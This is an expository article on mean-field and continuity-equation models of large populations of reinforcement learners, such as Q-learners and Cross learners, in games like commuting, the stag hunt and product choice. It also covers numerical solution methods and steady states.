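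The same problem appears without a large population. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* tested two Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma. When the agents ignored future rewards, they took different paths from the replicator equation but ended up near its resting point. When they gave future rewards a weight of 0.8, the equation did not change, because that weight cancels out of it. It predicted that the agents would settle within a few hundred steps, but in one run they seemed to have learnt to cooperate, and only began to oscillate after about two million steps. The paper also cites several studies, some of them recent, that use the replicator equation without mentioning that it describes a different algorithm.

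### When the replicator equation is right

The equation accurately models agents that update all their Q-values together, and Hu and colleagues say it is not wrong or inferior in general. If Ada and Ben could learn from both travel times each morning, they would follow the last column of the table.

An agent's learning can also approach its average rate if the agent learns slowly. Sato and Crutchfield stated explicitly that their agents take many actions between policy changes, enough to try each one. Tuyls and colleagues made the same assumption implicitly. The number of actions needed has to be found by testing, and *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* cites a test in which the approximation was good for batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds and poor for smaller ones. If each drive to work were one round, a commuter would have to keep the same policy for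 at least four years to complete such a batch.

The last option is to change the algorithm. In 2010 Kaisers and Tuyls noticed the mismatch and proposed frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which divides the learning rate by the probability of the action taken. The average change is then πⱼ × (α/πⱼ)(rⱼ − Qⱼ) = α(rⱼ − Qⱼ), as the replicator equation requires. They argued that the equation's behaviour was more desirable than that of ordinary Q-learning. That is a good reason to use the new algorithm when designing agents, but anyone modelling existing agents still has to find out which estimates those agents update.

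Frequency adjustment is also less reliable for rare actions. If α = 0.1 and an agent takes an action it had only a 1% chance of taking, the adjusted learning rate is 10, so a reward of −40 moves a Q-value of −30 to −130. Practical versions therefore multiply α by β/πⱼ, capped at 1, where β is a small constant. The replicator equation then holds with αβ in place of α, but only while every action's probability stays above β. Below that, as Abdallah and Kaisers point out, the agent is an ordinary Q-learner again, just where the adjustment matters most. They instead repeat the update 1/πⱼ times, which in this example takes the Q-value almost exactly to −40 and never past it. But the agent still learns about an action only when it takes it, so for actions with probabilities much lower than α, learning is slower than the replicator equation predicts.

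## Writing one equation for the whole population

The drift gives the speed at which one agent learns for given rewards, but the rewards depend on what the other agents do. An equation for the whole population takes three more steps. We replace the particular agents that each agent meets with the population average, count agents as they move through parameter space to get an equation for their density, and compute the average from that density.

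### Replacing opponents with an average

In the commuting town, the old road's travel time depends on the share of commuters who take it that morning. The first step is to replace this share with the average of the commuters' probabilities of taking that road. If 100,000 commuters each take it with probability 0.7, the actual share typically differs from 0.7 by about 0.0014, which changes the travel time by less than three seconds. With 1,000 commuters, the typical error in travel time is 26 seconds.

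Other models match agents in pairs to play a two-player game. In the 2019 model by Hu and colleagues, each agent plays m randomly drawn opponents in every round and receives its average reward. One of their games is the stag hunt, in which hunting a stag earns 4 if the opponent does the same and 0 if not, while hunting a hare earns 2 against a stag hunter and 1 against another hare hunter. Hunting a stag therefore earns 4s on average against an opponent who hunts a stag with probability s. Suppose s is 0.9 for half the population and 0.1 for the other half. A stag hunter expects 3.6 against an opponent from the first half and 0.4 against one from the second, so it expects 2 against a randomly drawn opponent. It would expect the same reward against an opponent with the population's average policy, s = 0.5.

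The two numbers agree because 4s is linear in s, meaning that its graph is a straight line. The same is true of any game with a fixed table of rewards, since the expected reward is a sum of table entries weighted by the opponent's probabilities. Hu and colleagues took a longer route. They wrote each opponent's policy as the population average plus a deviation, and expanded the reward in a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point by its value, slope, curvature and so on. They then dropped everything beyond the slope as negligible. A straight line has nothing beyond its slope, so the expansion loses nothing. The deviations average out because the opponents are a random draw from the population. (An agent never meets itself, which shifts the average by an amount of order 1/N.)

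This step ignores the luck of whom an agent meets and what they do. If the population average is 0.5, a stag hunter with a single opponent receives either 0 or 4, not the average reward of 2. The typical deviation from that average is 2 with one opponent, 0.28 with 50 and 0.06 with 999. Hu and colleagues note that the approximation improves as m grows, which is true of the reward in a single round. But the expected reward is the same for every m, and so is the average update, because a Q-learner changes its Q-value in proportion to the reward minus that Q-value. Luck still causes agents that start with the same Q-values to diverge, and describing this requires a diffusion term.

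Population games whose rewards do not come from a table can lack this linearity. In the El Farol bar problem, the reward for going out drops from 1 to −1 when attendance reaches 60%. If 1,000 agents each go with probability 0.59, average attendance is below the limit, but 600 or more turn up by chance on about 27% of evenings. The average reward for going out is therefore about 0.46, whereas the reward at average attendance is 1. With 100,000 agents, attendance practically never reaches 60%. In such a game, the mean-field approximation is accurate only when the population is large.

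Averaging over opponents also assumes that they are independent of the agent. *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations* (Perepelitsa, 2019) makes this assumption explicit. The derivation starts from the random process for all N agents, who meet in random pairs. Because each game involves two agents, the change in the distribution of single agents depends on the joint distribution of pairs. Perepelitsa replaces this joint distribution with the product of two single-agent distributions, which is correct if one player's parameters carry no information about the other's. This is plausible when thousands of agents meet at random and the same two rarely meet again, but wrong for two friends who play each other every day, because their shared history makes their parameters dependent.

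### Counting agents in a small box

Each agent can be represented as a point in parameter space. With two actions, this space is the interval from 0 to 1 for Cross learners and a plane for Q-learners. Agents move through this space as they learn, but none join or leave the population, so the number of agents in any region can change only when agents cross its boundary.

Suppose the town's 100,000 commuters are Cross learners with a step size of 0.01, and their probabilities π of taking the old road follow a bell curve with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.1. The old road then takes 41 minutes and earns a rescaled reward of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the ring road. The drift in π is 0.01 × π(1 − π) × (0.3 − 0.5), which is negative for everyone. Consider the roughly 2,540 commuters whose probability is between 0.60 and 0.61, and suppose that each commuter's probability changes at exactly the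 drift.

At the upper edge of this box, the density is 2.66 and the drift is −0.000476 per morning. Every commuter less than 0.000476 above the edge crosses it within a morning, so 100,000 × 2.66 × 0.000476 ≈ 126.6 commuters enter the box. At the lower edge, the density is 2.42 and the drift is −0.00048, so about 116.1 commuters leave. The box gains about 10.5 commuters per morning.

In symbols, let the box run from x to x + dx. Agents pass a point x at the rate N p(x,t) v(x), which is negative when they move down. The number in the box is N p dx, and it changes at the rate

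N dx ∂p/∂t = N p(x) v(x) − N p(x + dx) v(x + dx).

Dividing by N dx and letting the box shrink gives

∂p/∂t = −∂(p v)/∂x.

This is the continuity equation, which physicists use for anything that moves without appearing or vanishing. The number of agents has cancelled out.

The drift v has to stay inside the derivative. By the product rule, the right-hand side is −v ∂p/∂x − p ∂v/∂x. The first term shifts the curve along x. The second raises the curve where agents bunch together because those in front are moving more slowly than those behind, and lowers it where agents spread out because those in front are moving faster.

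With two Q-values, the box is a small rectangle. Agents cross its left and right sides at speed v₁ and its top and bottom at speed v₂, and the same count gives

∂p/∂t = −∂(p v₁)/∂Q₁ − ∂(p v₂)/∂Q₂.

For any number of parameters, the equation can be written as ∂p/∂t = −∇·(p v), where the divergence, ∇·, is the sum of the rates of change of each component along its own axis. Hu and colleagues did this count in 2019 for a box with k dimensions and 2k sides. They called the result a Fokker-Planck equation with zero diffusion, and in 2022 Hu and colleagues called the same equation a continuity equation.

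### Computing the average from the density

So far the count has treated the drift as given. The drift contains the rewards, the rewards depend on the population state o, and o is the average of the agents' policies. That average is an integral over the density, which mathematicians call the closure of the system because it leaves no unknown outside. For Q-learners the full system is

∂p/∂t = −Σⱼ ∂(p vⱼ)/∂Qⱼ,

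vⱼ(Q, o) = α πⱼ(Q) (rⱼ(o) − Qⱼ),

oⱼ(t) = ∫ πⱼ(Q) p(Q,t) dQ.

Here rⱼ(o) is the game's reward function, such as −(20 + 30 o₁) for the old road. In a two-player game with a reward table, the reward is a weighted sum of the table's entries. In the stag hunt, hunting stag earns 4 times the share of stag hunters, and hunting hare earns 1 plus that share. The 2022 paper by Hu and colleagues uses this to show that two-player games in which everyone plays everyone can be written as population games.

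With k actions, the lines for v and o each stand for k formulas. Only the top line is a differential equation, and substituting the other two into it leaves a single equation. This is why Hu and colleagues refer to three equations in their 2019 paper and one in their 2020 paper.

To see how the lines work together in one round, suppose half the town starts like Ada, with Q-values of −30 for the old road and −35 for the ring road, and the other half like Ben, with −40 and −45. The density then consists of two spikes, and both groups take the old road with probability 0.731 (α = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, as before).

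- The formula for o gives a share of 0.731 on the old road, so the drive takes 41.9 minutes.
- The formula for v gives each group's speed. The Adas' Q-value for the old road falls by 0.87 per morning, and their ring-road value stays put because it is already correct. The Bens' old-road value falls by 0.14 and their ring-road value rises by 0.27.
- The differential equation moves the spikes at these speeds. After one morning, the Adas take the old road with probability 0.695 and the Bens with probability 0.715. The share is now 0.705 and the drive takes 41.2 minutes.

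Then the cycle starts again with the new density.

The density appears explicitly in the differential equation and again inside the drift, which makes the equation nonlinear. If it were linear, we could solve it separately for the Adas and the Bens and add the solutions, but each group changes the other's travel times. In a town with only Adas, the drive on the second morning would take 40.9 minutes.

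In 2019 Hu and colleagues described their system as having a backward-forward structure, meaning that agents learn from the past and thereby change the future. This differs from the structure of a mean-field game, where a Fokker-Planck equation for the population is coupled to a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation for the best plan, which is solved backwards from the final date because a planner has to anticipate the future. Independent learners don't anticipate the future, so all three equations in Hu and colleagues' system run forward in time, and the starting density determines everything that follows.

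### The general theorem

Nothing in the box count is specific to Q-learning. In 2020 Hu and colleagues stated the result for independent learners in general. Suppose that every agent's critical parameters x obey

dx/dt = f(x, r, I, t), with r = g(x, t),

where r is the agent's reward and I is any extra information it has. Then, as the number of agents goes to infinity, the density obeys

∂p/∂t = −Σⱼ ∂/∂xⱼ [p fⱼ(x, g(x,t), I, t)].

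This is the continuity equation with drift f. To use the theorem, a modeller looks up or derives the drift for one agent and substitutes it for f. For Cross learners with two actions, for example, the equation is ∂p/∂t = −∂/∂π [p π(1 − π)(r₁ − r₂)].

The theorem requires every agent to have the same f, fixed settings and extra information, because the equation gives a single drift to all agents in the same box, which are those with the same parameters. If Ada and a neighbour have the same Q-values but learn at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, their drifts differ and no single v describes both. The same problem would arise if only half the commuters heard a radio bulletin.

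The drift must depend on an agent's present parameters and not on how the agent reached them, a condition called the Markov property. Ada and Ben showed that the policy of an ordinary Q-learner does not satisfy this condition.

Each component of f must also be differentiable with respect to its own parameter, so the drift can't jump. Gradient ascent fails this condition at the ends of the line, where its drift jumps to zero. With a step size of 0.05 and a reward difference of 0.2, a gradient learner that starts at π = 0.5 reaches 1 after 50 rounds and stops. Agents accumulate at exactly 1, and a smooth curve can't represent many agents at a single point. The equation still holds between the ends, but a modeller has to count the agents at each end separately. Cross learners avoid this problem because they slow down as they approach an end and, if they follow the drift exactly, never reach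 it.

A jump in how agents choose causes fewer problems for the equation than a jump in how they learn. *Learning by Fictitious Play in Large Populations* (Perepelitsa, 2019) studies agents that count their opponents' past actions and always play the best response to those counts. An agent's choice flips abruptly when its counts cross a threshold. But its counts change according to what its opponents do, and the opponents' flips average out to a smooth change across a varied population. The drift is the population's average best response minus a term for forgetting, and it is smooth in the agent's own counts. These agents observe what others do, so they are not independent learners and the 2020 theorem does not cover them, but the box count does.

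Hu and colleagues warn that their equation could lead to misleading conclusions if applied to populations that are structured or contain different kinds of agents, or to algorithms that learn about joint actions.

### Same parameters, different rewards

The remaining condition, r = g(x,t), requires agents with the same parameters to receive the same reward at the same moment. Most learners violate this condition if it is taken literally. If two commuters both have π = 0.7, one may take the old road and receive −41 while the other takes the ring road and receives −35. Gradient learners satisfy the condition because their update does not depend on which road they took.

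The 2020 derivation relies on this condition. It starts from a master equation, which adds up the rates at which agents arrive at x and subtracts the rates at which they leave. To get these rates, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent at x always moves by exactly f. Real Q-learners don't move this way. In the earlier 41-minute example, the commuter's Q-value falls by either 1.1 or nothing, never by the average of 0.80.

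When Hu and colleagues apply the theorem, they in effect take f to be the average update. Their formula for Cross learners contains the rewards of both actions, although each agent sees only one. With this f, the condition is harmless, because at any moment each action has one reward and each parameter value has one set of probabilities. The theorem is then correct for a population in which every agent moves by its average update. Showing whether it also holds for agents that move at random requires a separate argument. The 2020 derivation also cuts off a Taylor series after its first-order term without estimating the remainder.

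In 2022 Hu and colleagues supplied the argument for Q-learners. They follow population averages instead of individual moves. A test function θ is any smooth function of the Q-values. If θ is the Q-value for the old road, its average is the town's mean estimate of that road. If θ is the softmax probability of choosing the old road, its average is the share of commuters on it. Knowing how the average of every test function changes is equivalent to knowing how the density changes.

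Let rounds be δ apart, and let each update move a Q-value a fraction δα of the way to the reward. An agent takes action j with probability πⱼ(Q), and then only Qⱼ changes, by δα(rⱼ − Qⱼ). Expanding θ in a Taylor series and dividing by δ gives the rate at which the expected θ of an agent at Q changes:

α Σⱼ πⱼ (rⱼ − Qⱼ) ∂θ/∂Qⱼ + (α²δ/2) Σⱼ πⱼ (rⱼ − Qⱼ)² ∂²θ/∂Qⱼ² + smaller terms.

The calculation now includes the random choice by weighting every possible action by its probability. The slope term contains the drift α πⱼ(rⱼ − Qⱼ) and does not depend on δ. The curvature term contains the effect of randomness and shrinks in proportion to δ.

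For a numerical check, let θ be the square of the Q-value for the old road. A commuter with a Q-value of −30 takes that road with probability 0.73, the drive lasts 41 minutes, and α = 0.1. After one round, the square is 31.1² = 967.21 with probability 0.73 and still 900 otherwise, so on average it rises by 49.06. The slope term accounts for 48.18 of this and the curvature term for 0.88. If the morning's single round is split into ten short ones, the slope term stays the same and the curvature term falls to 0.09, and as δ goes to zero the curvature term vanishes.

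It remains to get rid of θ. Averaging the slope term over the population gives the integral of p vⱼ ∂θ/∂Qⱼ, summed over j. Integration by parts moves the derivative from θ to the density and changes the sign, provided that p falls to zero at extreme Q-values. The result is

∫ θ ∂p/∂t dQ = −∫ θ Σⱼ ∂(p vⱼ)/∂Qⱼ dQ.

This holds for every test function θ, so the two expressions multiplied by θ must be equal. That gives the continuity equation again, this time for agents that choose at random. The derivation does not assume a particular form for πⱼ(Q), so it covers other ways of turning Q-values into probabilities besides softmax.

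For actual commuters δ is 1, and the size of the neglected term depends on α. Each round adds an error of order α², and learning takes on the order of 1/α rounds, so the total error is of order α. At α = 0.1 the neglected randomness may already be visible.

### Who had the equation first

In 2019 Hu and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, their paper was the first to show formally how reinforcement learning unfolds in an infinitely large population. That seems right for equations describing the distribution of Q-values, but economists had written similar equations for other learning rules years earlier.

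Hopkins (1995), in *Learning, Matching and Aggregation*, gave an early example of why the distribution across agents matters. Agents meet at random and earn 0.5 each if they choose different actions and nothing if they choose the same one. Each agent keeps a weight for each action, adds to it what that action would have earned in the latest round, and plays the action with the higher weight. If everyone starts with weights of 0.25 and 0, everyone picks the first action, earns nothing and switches, and the population keeps switching together. If the first weight is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population, only half the agents switch after the first round, and the population reaches its equilibrium with half on each action.

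Ramsza and Seymour (2010), in *Fictitious play in an evolutionary environment*, derived a partial differential equation for a population that learns by fictitious play, the best-response rule that Perepelitsa later studied. They solved it explicitly and also derived a more accurate version with diffusion, which was much harder to analyse.

The closest predecessor is *Reinforcement learning in population games* (Lahkar and Seymour, 2013). Its agents are Cross learners in a population game, and its density is over policies. Lahkar and Seymour call their result the replicator continuity equation, since it reduces to the replicator equation when all agents start with the same policy. They had therefore already published the equation that the 2020 theorem yields for Cross learners. They also showed that in coordination games with three actions, the spread of the starting policies affects which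 equilibrium the population reaches. In one game with two actions, agents' policies continue to differ even as their average settles at the equilibrium. This can happen because the Cross drift is zero when r₁ = r₂, so every agent's policy stops changing once both actions earn the same reward.

Hu and colleagues (2022) explain that this work does not carry over to Q-learning, because a density over policies does not distinguish Ada from Ben.

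Perepelitsa's two papers appeared in 2019, the same year as the Q-learning equation. In the one on adaptive learning, each agent keeps a running total of the rewards from each action, giving older rewards less weight, and chooses actions in proportion to these totals. Perepelitsa calls the resulting equation a Fokker-Planck equation, although it has no diffusion term, and notes that the next-order approximation would add one. The paper on fictitious play gives that term explicitly. Its equation without diffusion has a simple solution when agents never forget, because the drift is then the same for all agents and the density moves through the space of counts without changing shape.

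Hu and colleagues added the equation for Q-values in 2019, the general theorem in 2020 and the treatment of random actions in 2022. Later work applied the approach to other parameters. Hu, Soh and Piliouras (2023), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games*, use a system of equations to describe what agents in several populations believe about the others. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, use a continuity equation for regrets and find that the variance of the regrets shrinks over time.

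*Modelling the Dynamics of Regret Minimization in Large Agent Populations*, an earlier model of regret published by Wang, Mu and colleagues in 2022, also starts from a master equation. An agent's regret for an action is how much more that action would have earned than the one it took, averaged over all past rounds. Each new round counts for less in this average as time t increases, so the drift contains a factor 1/t. Unlike the 2020 derivation, this one keeps the moves that follow from each action separate and weights them by the action's probability, so agents with the same regrets may receive different rewards.

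Their final formula has the velocity outside the derivative, but it should be inside. As printed, the formula omits the term for agents moving closer together, so it loses agents. With two actions, the area under the density would shrink in proportion to 1/t², and 99% of the population would vanish between t = 1 and t = 10. Their predictions agree with their simulations, so the error is probably in the printed formula and not in the program that solved it.

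## Solving the equation and reading the result

Most density equations have to be solved numerically, but the one for Cross learners with two actions reduces to a single ordinary differential equation. Its solution shows how a population's initial spread affects the way it evolves, and provides a known answer for testing numerical solvers.

### Cross learners, worked by hand

Let o be the share of a large population that chooses action A over action B. A pays r₁ = (1 + o)/2 and B pays r₂ = 0.75(1 − o). These are the rewards of the Mac and Windows game before its rules change, halved and raised by 0.25 to keep them between 0 and 1, as the Cross rule requires. The difference is

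r₁ − r₂ = 1.25o − 0.25,

so A is the better action when more than 20% of the population choose it.

An agent that chooses A with probability π has the drift π(1 − π)(1.25o − 0.25). The factor π(1 − π) differs from agent to agent, so the density changes shape as it moves. The factor disappears if we describe each agent by its log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)). The odds of A are the probability of A divided by the probability of B, so an agent at π = 0.25 has odds of 1/3 and log-odds of −1.10. The log-odds change 1/(π(1 − π)) times as fast as π does, which cancels the factor exactly:

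d/dt ln(π/(1 − π)) = 1.25o − 0.25.

The right-hand side is the same for every agent, so by time t all log-odds have shifted by the same amount, S(t), and all odds have been multiplied by e^S. The curve plotted against log-odds slides sideways without changing shape.

An agent that started at π₀ is now at π₀e^S / (1 − π₀ + π₀e^S). Averaging this over the starting density p₀ gives the share choosing A,

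o(S) = ∫ p₀(π₀) π₀e^S / (1 − π₀ + π₀e^S) dπ₀,

and the shift then follows from

dS/dt = 1.25 o(S) − 0.25, with S(0) = 0.

Because the starting density is known, o(S) is a known function of one number. This reduces the partial differential equation to one ordinary equation, whatever the shape of the starting density.

To get the density back, trace each agent to where it started. An agent now at π began at π₀ = π/(π + (1 − π)e^S). The agents in a narrow interval around π₀ now fill an interval of a different width around π, and correcting for the change of width gives

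p(π,t) = p₀(π₀) × e^S / (π + (1 − π)e^S)².

Suppose the agents start evenly spread between 0.05 and 0.45, with a density of 2.5. When S reaches ln 3, or about 1.1, every agent's odds have tripled. An agent that started at 0.25 is now at 0.5, and the agents that started at the two ends are at 0.14 and 0.71. The density is 1.0 at the lower end, 1.9 at 0.5 and 3.0 at the upper end, so it is no longer uniform but rises towards A.

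With k actions, the log ratio of an agent's probabilities for any two actions changes at a rate equal to the difference between their rewards, so k − 1 shifts describe the whole population. Few other learning rules can be described this way. Ada and Ben had the same odds but moved in opposite directions, so no common shift can describe Q-learners. In 2025, Hu and colleagues called their equation for regrets analytically unsolvable and tracked the mean and variance of its density instead.

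### Two populations with the same average

Two populations both have an average probability of 0.25 of choosing A. Every agent in the identical population is at 0.25, while the split population has half its agents at 0.05 and half at 0.45. A is better by 0.0625 in both.

The average probability rises at the reward difference times the average of π(1 − π). That average is 0.1875 for the identical population and 0.1475 for the split one, so the average probability starts rising at 0.0117 per unit of time in the identical population and at 0.0092 in the split one. (If agents multiply their updates by a step size of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 rounds.) The gap lasts. Solving the equation for S gives these times:

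| Share choosing A | Identical population | Split population |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| 90% | 10.1 | 13.8 |

Both populations end up choosing A, because a share above 20% raises S, and a higher S raises the share further. But a delay can change the outcome if the rules change. Suppose that at time 8 action B improves, so that A is better only when more than half the population choose it. By then 66% of the identical population choose A, so that population still ends up choosing A. Only 44% of the split population do, so it turns back and ends up choosing B, even though both populations started with the same average.

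The average policy does not determine its own future because π(1 − π) is nonlinear. If the drift were linear in an agent's own parameters, its average would depend only on the average parameters. Pinasco, Rodriguez-Cartabia and Saintier (2020) study such a case in *Evolutionary game theory in mixed strategies*. Their agents meet in pairs to play a zero-sum game, and both players then shift some probability from the losing action to the winning one. As long as every agent's policy stays away from the edges of the simplex, the drift is linear in the agent's own policy, and the average policy follows the replicator equation however spread out the policies are. For Q-learners, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the rate of change of the population state depends explicitly on the whole density, as it does for Cross learners.

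### Methods for a computer

Programs that solve a density equation repeat the cycle worked through earlier for the Adas and Bens, but they differ in how they store and move the density.

One can follow the paths of imaginary agents, which mathematicians call characteristics. Choose a few hundred starting points x and give each one the density there and the share of the population that it represents. Then move every point with the drift, using the weighted average of the points' policies as o. The density at a moving point changes at the rate

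dp/dt = −p × (∂v₁/∂x₁ + ∂v₂/∂x₂ + …),

which lowers it where neighbouring paths spread apart and raises it where they converge. The shares never change, so the total stays at 1. The weakness is that the points go where the agents go. In the Cross example they all crowd towards π = 1, and a region that few points visit gets a poor estimate.

A finite-volume method uses a fixed row of boxes and counts the agents that cross their edges, as in the count of commuters between 0.60 and 0.61. The simplest version assumes that the density at an edge equals the density in the box the agents are leaving. In a time step Δt the agents travel a distance |v|Δt, so a fraction C = |v|Δt/Δx of the agents in a box of width Δx moves to the next box.

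The method is stable only if C, the fraction of its agents that a box sends on in one step, is at most 1. At C = 1.2 a box would send on 120% of its agents and keep −20%, and the errors would grow at every step until the results were meaningless. In the Cross example the drift is at most 0.25, for an undecided agent when everyone else chooses A. With 200 boxes of width 0.005, Δt must be at most 0.02, or two rounds at a step size of 0.01. With two Q-values, the limit applies to the sum of the fractions leaving through both sides of a box. If the Q-values in the product-choice game range from −1.5 to 1.5, with 200 boxes per axis and α = 0.1, the program needs up to 20 steps per round.

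The answer can be inaccurate even within the limit. Suppose all the agents are in one box and C = 0.1. They should all move a tenth of a box, but the method moves a tenth of them a whole box and leaves the rest where they are. Over many steps, this turns a spike into a bell curve. If the spike travels a distance d at constant speed, the curve's standard deviation is √(d(1 − C)Δx). For d = 0.25 on the 200-box grid, that is about 0.034, or nearly seven boxes, and halving it takes four times as many boxes. This artificial smearing matters because it turns a population of identical agents into a varied one, which learns at a different speed. More elaborate versions of the method reduce the smearing by estimating how the density slopes within each box.

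In 2020, Hu and colleagues solved their equations with the finite-difference method, which stores the density at grid points and replaces each derivative with a difference between neighbouring points. Combining slopes taken from the points on both sides with simple forward steps in time amplifies small ripples at every step, so the program should take the slope from the side the agents come from.

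The scheme should also difference the product p·v as a whole. If it first expands the product into −v ∂p/∂x − p ∂v/∂x, the errors in the two terms do not cancel, and the total drifts away from 1. In the Cross example, the total shrinks to e^(−SΔx) while agents move towards A. When an agent that started at 0.25 reaches 0.9, S is 3.3. By then a grid with a spacing of 0.005 has lost 1.6% of the population, and one with 0.02 has lost 6.4%. Rescaling the total to 1 after each step hides this error but does not remove it.

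Printing the total probability at every step is useful, but a total of 1 is only weak evidence that the solution is accurate, because a finite-volume method that smears the distribution also conserves the total. For Q-learners, the grid should cover all possible rewards and all starting Q-values, so that the drift points inwards at the edges and no agents leave the grid.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* uses a fixed lattice differently. Its agents have two parameters, the probabilities of cooperating after the other player cooperates and after it defects. At each learning step, the program moves the agents at a lattice point according to the learning rule, and they usually land between lattice points. It then divides them among the four surrounding points, giving more to the nearer ones. This preserves the total number of agents. Agents can cross several cells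 in one step without making the calculation unstable, but each division smears the density a little.

A particle method needs no grid. The program draws, say, 1,000 agents from the starting density and moves each one with the drift, using their average policy as o. Pinasco and colleagues show that if the starting distribution consists of 1,000 points, the moving points solve the density equation exactly. They ran such a calculation with 1,000 points and a standard fourth-order stepping method.

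Each particle needs its own equation, but 1,000 particles can represent 100,000 commuters, and more are needed only for greater accuracy. If the starting probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1, a random draw of 1,000 estimates the average with a typical error of about 0.003, and evenly spaced draws do better. Much larger simulations are also feasible, and Bouteiller et al. (2026), in *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 200,000 agents that learn from games against random opponents. However, particles give a histogram instead of a curve, and with 1,000 particles the histogram is ragged.

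When a grid is feasible and the starting density is smooth, a finite-volume method gives the whole density curve and lets you add a diffusion term later. Characteristics give a sharper curve when there is no diffusion. Particles suit spiky starting distributions and learners with too many parameters for a grid. The Cross example is a good test of any of these methods. If every agent starts at 0.25, the average should reach 0.5 at time 6.59 and 0.9 at time 10.09. A method that smears the density will reach these values too late.

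### When all agents start alike

If all agents start with the same parameters, the density is a single spike. Every agent has the same drift, so the spike moves without spreading, and we only need to solve for its position. Hu and colleagues (2022) show that for Q-learners this leaves one drift equation per action, with the agents' shared policy as the population state. With two actions, two equations replace a density over a plane and are quick to solve. The same method works for a few groups if the agents within each group start with the same parameters. The town of Adas and Bens needs four equations, two for each group, with o as the average over the groups.

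Hu and colleagues also point out that a homogeneous population behaves like one individual. We can therefore model Q-learning with two players, or any small number, by giving each player its own set of these equations with the rewards of the actual game.

The two equations can also be plotted as a vector field, with Q₁ on one axis, Q₂ on the other, and an arrow at each point showing the direction in which a population there would move. Following the arrows from any starting point shows where the population goes. This works only for a homogeneous population, because the movement of a varied one depends on its whole density.

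### Where Cross learners come to rest

A density is steady when it no longer changes anywhere. For Cross learners this requires that no agents flow past any point between 0 and 1. The flow is p × π(1 − π)(r₁ − r₂), so there are two ways to stop it:

- No agent is strictly between 0 and 1. Some agents always choose A, the others always choose B, and any split between them is steady.
- The two actions earn the same reward. In the example, any distribution with an average of 0.2 is steady, whether all agents are at 0.2 or half are at 0.1 and half at 0.3.

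Hu and colleagues (2020) found only the splits, the steady states in which every agent sits at one of the two ends. They set the change in the density to zero and cancelled r₁ − r₂ from both sides, which is valid only if r₁ − r₂ is not zero. The remaining equation has the solution c/(π(1 − π)). The area under this curve is infinite unless c shrinks to zero and all the agents sit at the two ends. They added, correctly, that it doesn't matter which end each agent is at.

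A steady state can be unstable. If the population's average is exactly 0.2 and a few agents are nudged towards A, A becomes slightly better, so all agents shift towards it, which makes A better still. If everyone started at 0.2, the deviation grows by 20% per unit of time and doubles in about 3.5 units. A nudge the other way sends the population to B.

Now take a population in which 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B. Since A is better here, an A-chooser whose probability of choosing A is nudged down to 0.99 returns to 1, but a B-chooser nudged up to 0.01 also drifts all the way to 1. The split therefore lasts only as long as nobody disturbs the B-choosers. The same argument rules out splits with fewer than 20% on A, where disturbed A-choosers drift to B. The only steady states that survive every small disturbance are everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B.

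Pinasco and colleagues proved a similar result for their own learning rule. When one of two actions wins, every agent that starts with a nonzero probability of choosing it ends up choosing it, while agents that start at exactly zero stay there. In their calculation, 300 of the 1,000 points started at zero and the rest between 0 and 0.3. The population ended with 30% still at zero and 70% choosing the winning action. Anyone who starts simulated Cross learners at exactly 0 or 1 builds in a permanent minority of this kind, perhaps unintentionally.

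In games where popularity lowers the reward, the average instead recovers from a nudge. If a nudge puts more than half the drivers in the commuting town on the old road, that road gets slower, and drivers shift back until both roads take 35 minutes again. Their average returns to 0.5, but individual drivers need not return to where they were, because the shift stops as soon as the average is right. Whatever spread the drivers have at that moment remains, which is the lasting variety that Lahkar and Seymour found.

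Some populations never settle. For games like rock-paper-scissors, Pinasco and colleagues prove that a population starting close enough to equal use of all actions cycles, and that its whole distribution returns to its starting shape each time.

### Where Q-learners come to rest

If a population of Q-learners is steady, so are the rewards. With fixed rewards, each agent's Q-values head for those rewards, because softmax gives every action some probability and the agent never quite stops trying it. In a steady state all agents therefore hold the same, correct Q-values, and their policies follow from these:

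Qⱼ = Rⱼ(o) for every action j, and o = softmax(τR(o)).

Here Rⱼ(o) is the reward for action j at population state o. The spread that Cross learners can keep forever disappears. For two actions, with o now the share choosing the first, the condition shortens to

ln(o/(1 − o)) = τ(R₁(o) − R₂(o)),

which one can solve by trying values of o. Game theorists call a solution a quantal response equilibrium. It is usually not a Nash equilibrium, since agents keep taking the worse action some of the time. Suppose the ring road took 32 minutes instead of 35. At the Nash equilibrium 40% of the commuters would take the old road, but Q-learners with τ = 0.2 would settle at 44%. The old road would then take just over 33 minutes, and its extra users would keep losing a minute.

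The formula explains several simulation results. In the public goods game, defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating, so with τ = 2 the share of defectors should settle at 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Hu and colleagues (2020) observed that the share stabilised at around 70%, although the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to defect.

Wang and colleagues compared a game in which cooperating is always better with a prisoner's dilemma that simply swaps the two actions' rewards. They found that the results were not mirror images. With their τ of 2, the formula gives 98% cooperation in one game and 10% in the other. When cooperators are common, the better action's lead is nearly 2, but among defectors it is only 1.1, so softmax favours it less strongly. (Their drift uses the population's average probability of choosing an action in place of the agent's own. This changes the path but not the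 resting points.)

The condition can have several solutions, which leaves open which one the agents will reach. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one of two known shortcomings of Q-learning. The other is that the agents may not settle at all.

In the product-choice game, where a Mac is worth 0.5 + o and a Windows computer 1 − 1.5o, the number of solutions depends on τ:

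| τ | Share choosing Macs at rest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 3 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 99.99% or more, 12% (unstable) or 0.8% |

When τ is below about 7.8, there is only one steady state, in which most agents choose Macs. Everyone choosing Windows is a Nash equilibrium of the game, but at these values of τ the Q-learners explore too much to stay there, and enough of them keep buying Macs to learn that Macs are better. When τ is above 7.8, there is also a stable state with few Mac users. A third solution lies between the two stable states, but it is unstable, so a small push in either direction moves the population away from it.

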